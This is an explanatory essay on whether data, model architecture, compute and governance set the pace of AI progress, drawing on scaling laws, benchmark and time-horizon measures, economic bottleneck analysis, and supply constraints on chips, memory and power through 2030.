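# Data, model architecture, compute and governance as limits on the pace of AI progress

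## The claim and the terms it uses

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a developer adjusts using data until the network does a task well. The abilities of neural networks have grown quickly since the early 2010s, when researchers began to train them on graphics chips. Forecasters disagree about how fast this growth can go and how long it can last. Many of them ask what goes into a better model, how much of it the world can supply, and which input will run short first. In one version of this reasoning, data, model architecture, compute and governance are the four foundations that set how fast the most capable AI systems can improve.

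Data is the text, images, recordings and practice tasks that a model learns from. Architecture is the design of the network, as distinct from its data and training method. Compute is computing power. Governance covers the laws, government decisions and companies' own rules that affect what developers build, train or release.

Progress means an advance in a capability frontier, the best performance that any AI system has reached on a given kind of task. Mathematics, software and robotics each have their own frontier, and these need not move together. An input can limit progress by imposing a ceiling, a level that performance cannot pass while the input stays fixed, or a speed limit, a maximum rate of improvement. Someone could believe that there is no ceiling below human expertise and still think that the pace of chip factory construction determines when AI reaches that level.

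### The five premises

The claim is a reconstruction from the work of several people, most of whom wrote about three inputs. No single author defends it in exactly this form. It depends on five premises.

The first premise is that progress at the frontier of AI needs all four foundations (data, model architecture, compute and governance). We can test this by looking for advances that came while one of the four did not improve.

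Premise 2 is that there is a limit to how fast each foundation can expand. The evidence is measured growth and the time it takes to build a chip plant, collect a dataset or find a better design.

The third premise is that more of one foundation cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Relevant evidence includes economists' estimates of how easily one input can replace another and the record of developers who had to work with too few chips.

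Premise 4 is that the same four foundations matter for every kind of capability. Comparing mathematics, software, robotics and medicine will show whether this is true.

Premise 5 is that no limit outside the list binds sooner than those on it. A limit is binding if relaxing it, with everything else unchanged, would speed up progress. The way to test this premise is to examine the candidates the list omits, such as money, skilled researchers and the speed at which businesses adopt AI.

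Some premises matter more to the argument than others. Premise 1 is nearly trivial if it means only that a model needs some data and some chips, and more interesting if it means that continued progress needs more or better of each. If premise 3 is false, a shortage does little harm, because a developer who runs out of text can buy more computing power instead. If premise 5 is false, the four foundations may all be real limits without affecting the actual pace, because something else stops progress first.

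### From three inputs to four

The list began with the three factors that *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, OpenAI, 2018) named as driving AI forward: algorithmic innovation, data and the compute available for training. The paper counted interactive environments, in which a system learns by acting, as a form of data. It measured only compute, because the other two factors are hard to track. Compute in prominent training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017. Estimates of compute are still much firmer than estimates of the other inputs.

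Data, algorithms and computing power are usually called the "AI triad". Ben Buchanan gave them that name in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Buchanan summarised the idea: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, follows the political scientist Allan Dafoe in describing AI governance as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Governance therefore works through the other three inputs (data, model architecture and compute), and it has mostly worked through compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain that compute is easier to control because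 chips are physical objects that a government can detect, count and withhold, and a handful of firms control key steps in making them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. They write that policymakers could use this control to change the overall pace of AI progress, among other things.

Kembery adds that the lever is strong only while capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and that small, efficient models would weaken it. There is also a risk of counting one shortage twice, because a laboratory that lacks chips due to an export rule is limited by both compute and governance.

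The four-part list differs from the triad in two further respects. First, Sastry and colleagues include human capital, the skilled people who produce and combine the other inputs. They point out that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as was available before. The four foundations leave people out, so they have to be considered under premise 5. Second, "algorithms" in the triad covers training methods as well as architecture. Much recent improvement has come from new ways of training networks of broadly familiar design, which an account of architecture alone would miss. The wider term is software progress, meaning any improvement in algorithms or data that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability.

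### How developers make a model

Developers start by choosing the training data, how many times the network will go through it, and the network's architecture, including its number of layers. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, each a short piece such as a word or part of a word. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the network's representation of every token with information from the tokens before it, weighted by relevance. Chips can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so transformers suit hardware that does many calculations in parallel.

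In pre-training, the next stage, the network predicts the next token of a text, a program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and an optimisation procedure changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make the right token a little more likely. This happens an immense number of times. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which Buchanan used as an example, engineers assembled almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, and trained a network with 175 billion parameters.

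A pre-trained network can continue a text, but it is not yet a good assistant or problem-solver. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, and then by reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning environment is a task with an automatic grader. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to high scores more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of intermediate work before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models" in September 2024. They were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

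The method works best where a computer can check the result, for example whether code runs or a sum is correct. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example.

After training, a model is deployed, and many copies of it run at once. Compute therefore has three uses: training compute for the final training runs, experimental compute for the research trials that precede them, and inference compute for running finished models. All three compete for the same chips. The distinction between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out its attempts, as it does for a customer, before a grader can score them.

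Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. They often measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, because chips differ so much in computing power. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents.

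### The scaling law

Pre-training has a useful regularity. As a model and its dataset grow, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law. The best-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the laboratory DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. The term A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data.

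Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of about 0.3, so using ten times as many parameters halves the size term but leaves the data term unchanged. If D stays fixed while N grows indefinitely, the loss approaches E + B/D^b but never falls below it. This limit is a ceiling in the exact sense, and it is the clearest mathematical support for the idea that more of one input cannot fully replace another.

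The cost of training follows from a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the two formulas, halving both reducible terms takes ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and therefore a hundred times the compute.

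The constants are specific to one training recipe, and a better architecture or cleaner data would change them, so the ceiling applies only to that recipe. The law also describes prediction error in pre-training, which differs from the ability to repair a program or prove a theorem.

### How researchers measure the pace

For abilities of that kind researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long trends, because models soon reach nearly full marks and the test can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

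score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. In this formula C_m stands for the capability of the model and D_b for the difficulty of the benchmark (they have nothing to do with the C and D of the scaling law), while α_b says how steeply scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The overlaps do the joining. An old model and a new one may never have taken the same test, but models between them have taken both the easy tests and the hard ones, and this places all of them on one line.

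Epoch AI set the published scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The training method can make a large difference to a model's score. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, scored 138. GPT-5 came out six months later and scored 12 points more with less training compute, after OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

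The index's main weakness is that it assumes one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is false. GPT-6 Astra has the highest scores overall and in mathematics (170), but it trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. An average like this can rise steadily while the best score in one area barely changes.

The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. METR hires experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve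 crosses 50 percent. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an AI can work unattended. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that by early March Claude Opus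 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too low.

That estimate also shows the measure's weakness, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. In May 2026 it added a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, with tasks far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

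Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans affect AI time horizons more than they affect the horizons' growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

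A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through that easier range after early 2023, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration since then.

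The two measures agree on the recent pace. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The index's rise of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. Because the conversion is based on METR's own data, the match is little more than a consistency check.

### The frontier in late 2026

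Progress may now be faster than these trends suggest. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase.

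Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's public scores are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 18 points in the following year. The yearly gain thus grew by about 40 percent, which is near the bottom of METR's range.

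The gains are also uneven. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these than on coding. They were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

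## What it means for a constraint to bind

An input binds when its shadow price is above zero. The shadow price is the standard measure of the effect of a small increase in an input's supply, and it equals the gain in output from one more unit.

### Shadow prices

*Duality*, a textbook chapter by Van Roy and Mason, describes a company that makes cars and trucks in four plants, each with a fixed capacity. Each car earns $3,000 and each truck $2,500. The most profitable plan is to build about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, which earns $77.3 million. Under that plan, the metal stamping and engine plants run at full capacity, while car assembly runs at about 90 percent and truck assembly at about 43 percent.

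One percent more stamping capacity would raise profit by about $681,000, and one percent more engine capacity by about $92,000. More room to assemble cars or trucks would add nothing, because the company does not fill the room it has. Mathematicians call this complementary slackness. For every input, at the best plan,

(amount available − amount used) × shadow price = 0

so an input in surplus always has a shadow price of zero.

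Shadow prices hold only for small changes. The numbers in the example imply that extra stamping capacity is worth $681,000 per percent for about the first 5.5 percent. Beyond that, the car assembly plant is full and more stamping capacity is worth nothing. Engine capacity is worth much less per percent but keeps its value through an expansion of about a third, until truck assembly fills up. The constraint that is most valuable to relax may therefore stop binding after a small investment.

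In AI the output is the pace at which the capability frontier advances, measured for example in points per year on Epoch AI's index, and the inputs include chips and training tokens. The gain from one more chip is hard to compare with the gain from one more token, so economists use percentages. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If one percent more compute raised the pace by half a percent and one percent more data raised it by a tenth of a percent, compute would be the tighter constraint.

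By complementary slackness, if a laboratory leaves usable chips idle, chips do not limit it. Chips that are always busy may still not limit it much, because a laboratory with more computing power than good ideas can fill the time with experiments of little value.

### Necessary inputs, high costs, ceilings and speed limits

An input can be indispensable without binding. In the factory, extra car assembly capacity would add nothing to profit, but if the car assembly plant closed, the company could build only trucks and its profit would fall to about $37.5 million. Similarly, nobody can train a language model without text, but it doesn't follow that another trillion words would help. Premise 1 of the argument is about what progress needs and premise 5 is about what binds, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

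A high cost does not show that a constraint binds, either. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005), a paper on why poor countries grow slowly, considers a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily. Abolishing the tax may do almost nothing for growth if businesses see little worth investing in. Likewise, an AI developer might pay a great deal for expert-written training examples and gain little from doubling their number.

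A ceiling on output doesn't always bind. The car assembly plant imposes a ceiling of about 22,500 cars, but the company makes 20,400, so the ceiling doesn't affect its plans. An input can also bind without imposing a ceiling, if more of it always helps and any level of output is achievable.

Slow growth in an input limits the pace of AI progress only if that input binds. A teaching calculator from Stanford treats usable computing power as a chain of four layers, with default annual growth rates of 45 percent for chips, 28 percent for memory bandwidth, 15 percent for energy and 35 percent for networks. The whole chain grows only as fast as its slowest layer, so energy limits growth to 15 percent. If the user raises energy growth to 50 percent, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck at 28 percent. The calculator's makers call it a toy, and it ignores spare capacity. The slowest-growing layer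 is the bottleneck only if there is none of it to spare. If data centres started with twice the energy they needed, chips growing at 45 percent a year would take about three years to use up the surplus, and energy would not slow growth during that time.

### How easily one input replaces another

How much a shortage matters depends on whether other inputs can do the same work. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one, for two inputs X and Z with equal weights, is

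Y = (½X^r + ½Z^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and output equals the smaller of the two. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(XZ), the Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their average.

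Suppose X and Z both start at 1, so output is also 1, and then only X grows. The table shows the resulting output.

| Elasticity of substitution | X doubles | X grows tenfold | X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | at most 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | at most 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.94 | at most 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | no limit |

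A fixed input caps output only when the elasticity is below one. At exactly one, output can keep growing, but doubling it takes four times as much X, and raising it tenfold takes a hundred times as much. A shortage of data can therefore stop progress only if the elasticity is below one, but it can slow progress even at an elasticity of one.

Even an elasticity below one may not matter in practice. At 0.9, the cap is 512 times the starting level. The rows for 0.9 and 1 are nearly identical when X doubles, and they differ by only 7 percent when it grows tenfold. Past data covering a modest range of inputs could therefore fit either row equally well, although only the 0.9 row implies an eventual cap. This complicates forecasts of AI research, because the prospects for a runaway acceleration depend heavily on the elasticity, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025)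 found.

The elasticity also depends on how much producers can rearrange their work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity below one between them. They call these tasks weak links, because total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Within each task, however, machines can replace people completely once they are cheap enough. As more tasks pass to machines, the economy can replace labour with capital more easily than the elasticity between tasks suggests. A laboratory that loses a tenth of its chips has few options that week, but over two years it could redesign its models and training methods around the chips it has.

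### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a simpler version of the same idea. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four for writing code and six for running experiments. If an AI system writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, a speed-up of 1.56. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take six weeks, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1.67.

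The experiments become a tighter constraint as the coding gets faster. After the tenfold improvement, coding takes up only 6 percent of the project, and speeding it up further would save little time. Doubling the speed of the experiments would then cut the project from 6.4 weeks to 3.4. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a similar example: computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

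With p equal to one half, Amdahl's law gives the same values as the 0.5 row of the table, 1.33 when the part becomes twice as fast and at most 2 when it becomes infinitely fast. Using the law therefore means assuming an elasticity of 0.5, which can be too pessimistic. The law holds the job fixed, but researchers who can write code with almost no effort may change how they work, for example by testing ideas more thoroughly on small models and running fewer large experiments. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a related objection in 1988, that people with faster machines tend to take on bigger problems.

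### Tests from growth diagnostics

Nobody knows the production function for AI progress, so nobody can calculate the shadow prices directly. Development economists have the same difficulty with countries, and Hausmann and colleagues proposed a way round it called growth diagnostics. They wanted to know why some countries had grown slowly after extensive reforms, and concluded that the reforms had removed obstacles that were not binding. A government cannot list every obstacle to growth or work out how easing one will affect the others, so they advise looking for the few with the largest direct effect.

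Hausmann and colleagues mainly compared Brazil and El Salvador around 2000. Both countries saved and invested little, so a shortage of savings could have explained slow growth in either. In Brazil, the government and businesses paid very high interest rates, at one point above 30 percent after inflation for overnight loans, and the economy grew faster when foreign money was easier to borrow. Salvadoran banks had more money than local borrowers wanted, and lent the surplus to companies in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment barely changed. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that savings limited growth in Brazil but not in El Salvador.

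Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, developed the approach into a working method. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, uses four tests from it. In plain terms, MCC's *Constraints Analysis* asks:

- whether the scarce input has a high price;
- whether investment or growth moves when its availability changes;
- whether people accept large costs or risks to get round the shortage;
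- whether activities that need little of the input do well while those that need a lot struggle, as camels thrive in a desert and hippos do not.

A small quantity of something does not by itself show that its supply is the binding constraint. A country's businesses may borrow little because banks are short of money, or because bad roads have left businesses with nothing worth borrowing for.

All four tests can be applied to AI, with some care. The price test works best for chips, which have a market. Stanford's calculator page attributes Nvidia's very high profit margins to chips having been the bottleneck. But AI companies also buy chips to serve customers, so the price reflects the revenue chips bring in as well as their value to research. A boom in paying users could push the price up even if more chips would do little to improve the most advanced models. The price test hardly works for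 architecture and governance, because nobody sells undiscovered designs and a company usually cannot pay to be exempt from a law.

The other tests then matter more. If developers spend months rewriting software to run on weaker chips, or rent computing power abroad at a premium, the lengths they go to are a rough measure of how much the shortage limits them. Changes over time are also informative. Rodrik (2013) writes in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* that "a constant cannot explain a change." Any account of why progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024 therefore has to identify something that changed at about that time, not a shortage that was equally severe before and after.

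Rodrik accepts that analysts can never be sure they have found the right constraint, and that what counts as a signal depends on their model of the economy. He argues that the method still improves the debate, because anyone who recommends a remedy has to name the constraint it would relieve and give evidence that it binds. The uncertainty is probably worse in AI, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier and they publish little about their inputs, whereas development economists can compare dozens of countries.

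### Two thought experiments

One way to test whether compute is a tight constraint is to ask what would happen if every laboratory's chips doubled overnight, along with the power, memory and networks to run them, while its researchers, text and ideas stayed the same. If progress became much faster, compute was a tight constraint, whereas if progress hardly changed, something else was. The test includes power, memory and networks because many of the new chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity. By complementary slackness, idle chips have a shadow price of zero, meaning that adding another would not speed up progress.

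Part of the gain would happen only once. If the laboratories' compute was going to double within a year anyway, doubling it now would put them a year ahead only in compute. Larger training runs would produce a jump in performance, but the pace after that would depend on how quickly compute and the other inputs kept growing. More compute for experiments could have a longer effect by helping researchers find better methods sooner.

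We would also learn very little about ceilings from a single doubling of compute. If both exponents in the scaling law are 0.3, and a developer divides its compute optimally between model size and data, doubling compute with fresh text to match lowers the reducible error by about 10 percent. Doubling it with no new text, and using all of it on a larger model, lowers the error by about 9 percent. After ten doublings, the reducible error is down by 65 percent with fresh text but only 44 percent without it, and without fresh text it can never fall by more than half. A developer could therefore go through several doublings before noticing that data was running short.

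If the world stopped making chips, AI progress would continue, because the existing chips would work for years and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. Companies would probably move some chips from serving customers to research. The value of an additional chip would rise steadily as ideas, data and trained staff accumulated and the number of working chips slowly fell.

How long progress could continue would depend partly on how much AI systems can speed up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for improvement to accelerate without growth in compute or human labour, each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 percent since the launch of coding agents. If that is right, progress with a fixed stock of chips would gradually slow, although they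 also find that the figure has been rising.

The second experiment, in which chip production halts, shows that progress depends on chips, but not that chips are the binding constraint. A halt in electricity generation would do even more harm, whether or not the laboratories had power to spare today. The test of whether an input binds now is whether adding more of it would speed up progress.

### One laboratory or the whole world, one input or several

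A constraint can bind a laboratory or a country without slowing the worldwide frontier. If an export rule deprives a laboratory of chips, its models will improve more slowly, but the frontier will slow only if that laboratory would have taken the lead or its ideas would have helped the laboratories ahead of it. Evidence that a shortage hurts companies in one country is therefore weak evidence about the overall pace of AI progress.

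An input can limit the field as a whole even when each of the richest laboratories can solve its own shortage with money. A rich laboratory that runs short of chips or experienced researchers can outbid its rivals for them, and may hardly notice the shortage. This does not work for all the laboratories together, because hiring someone from a rival does not add to the number of researchers in the world.

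Several inputs can bind at once, as stamping and engine capacity did in the factory. MCC usually identifies two or three binding constraints in a country. Unless inputs work in strictly fixed proportions, a little more of any one usually raises output, and the useful question is by how much. With the table's elasticity of 0.5, one percent more of either X or Z raises output by about half a percent when the two are equal. When X is ten times as plentiful as Z, one percent more Z raises output by 0.91 percent and one percent more X by only 0.09 percent, so Z is by far the tighter constraint.

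Premise 5 has to allow that more money or skilled staff could speed up AI progress somewhat without refuting the claim that data, architecture, compute and governance set the pace. The claim fails if relaxing one of the omitted limits would speed up progress more than relaxing any of these four.

The ranking also changes as progress continues. The Dominican Republic grew very fast for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, despite weak institutions, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues think growth itself had made the institutions matter more, so that weaknesses that did little harm when the country was poorer became serious obstacles.

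## Compute: chips, memory, power and how labs divide them

Growth has also created new bottlenecks in the supply of computing power. When AI chips were a small part of the semiconductor business, their designers could get more of a scarce component by outbidding phone makers. AI chip designers now buy nearly all of the world's supply of some components, so chip output can grow only as fast as the factories making those components expand.

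### From wafer to finished chip

A few companies, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design AI chips but do not make them. They send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. Each wafer yields many logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. TSMC then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that all these companies have to expand in step.

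Wafer production takes the longest to expand. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for the equipment to arrive, and that a new cutting-edge plant takes four to five. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that these lines have run at or above 100 percent since late 2025, partly because TSMC postpones maintenance. Customers have booked the newer 2-nanometre lines through 2028, and they booked all the output of a planned fourth plant in Arizona before TSMC broke ground.

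Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four largest American chip designers used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones and personal computers used much of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by paying more. This is harder now because new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin use the heavily used 3-nanometre process.

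Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. They sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and the designers' share fell to between 80 and 85 percent. Some shortage remains. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because of packaging.

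Memory became the scarcest component in 2025, and by the second half of that year the four designers were buying almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the world. One reason is that each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the earlier H200. A gigabyte of HBM also takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Manufacturers had also cut investment in new plants in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. Some customers have offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

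Spending is a rough measure of each component's growth. The four designers' spending on components grew about 2.4-fold, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Spending on logic dies grew at about the same rate, staying at 13 to 14 percent of the total, while spending on packaging roughly doubled. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion total increase.

### Buildings and electricity

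Finished chips need a data centre, which usually takes one to two years to build. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days, but this was exceptional.

AI chips also need electricity. An H100, together with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws up to 1,700 watts. By the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI expects those that serve AI to take two to three. Buying power from an existing plant is quicker but can lead to disputes. When Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit the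 amount to 300, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs.

Power is easier to buy than chips for a customer willing to pay extra. Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power a large training run to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. A developer that has paid for the chips loses more by leaving them idle than by overpaying for a gas turbine. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a 2026 interview that the United States was adding about 20 gigawatts that year and that power there would not be a serious obstacle.

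### The tightest link in 2024, 2025 and 2026

CNAS reports that power was the most common constraint on AI companies' computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production replaced it in 2026. Within chip production, the shortage moved from packaging to memory during 2025, and in 2026 logic wafers and memory were both in very short supply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of the bottleneck: "Right now, again, it's chips."

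The main constraint differed between companies because each has its own contracts. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their constraint had shifted from power to chips. A power shortage can also cause a chip shortage, because a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

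| Step | Usual lead time | Recent growth | When it was reported as tightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 2 years to upgrade a plant, 4 to 5 to build one | Spending up about 2.4-fold in 2025 | 2026 |
| Packaging | Shortage took about two years to ease | Spending roughly doubled in 2025 | 2023 to early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Several years for a new plant | Total bandwidth up more than fourfold a year | 2025 and 2026 |
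| Data centres | 1 to 3 years | Computing power of the largest site up 3.3-fold a year | Not named |
| Electric power | 2 to 3 years for a large plant | Power of the largest site up 2.3-fold a year | 2024 and 2025 |

The bottleneck could move again. Patel expects ASML's lithography machines to be the main constraint by 2030.

### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that, if money were no obstacle, developers could carry out a training run of up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 needed, and GPT-4 needed about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. To reach this level, training compute would have to keep growing about fourfold a year, as it had until then. Epoch AI considered three limits besides data.

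| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | Does not depend on supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. Those chips needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again, and that training would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A separate estimate by Epoch AI gives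 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030.

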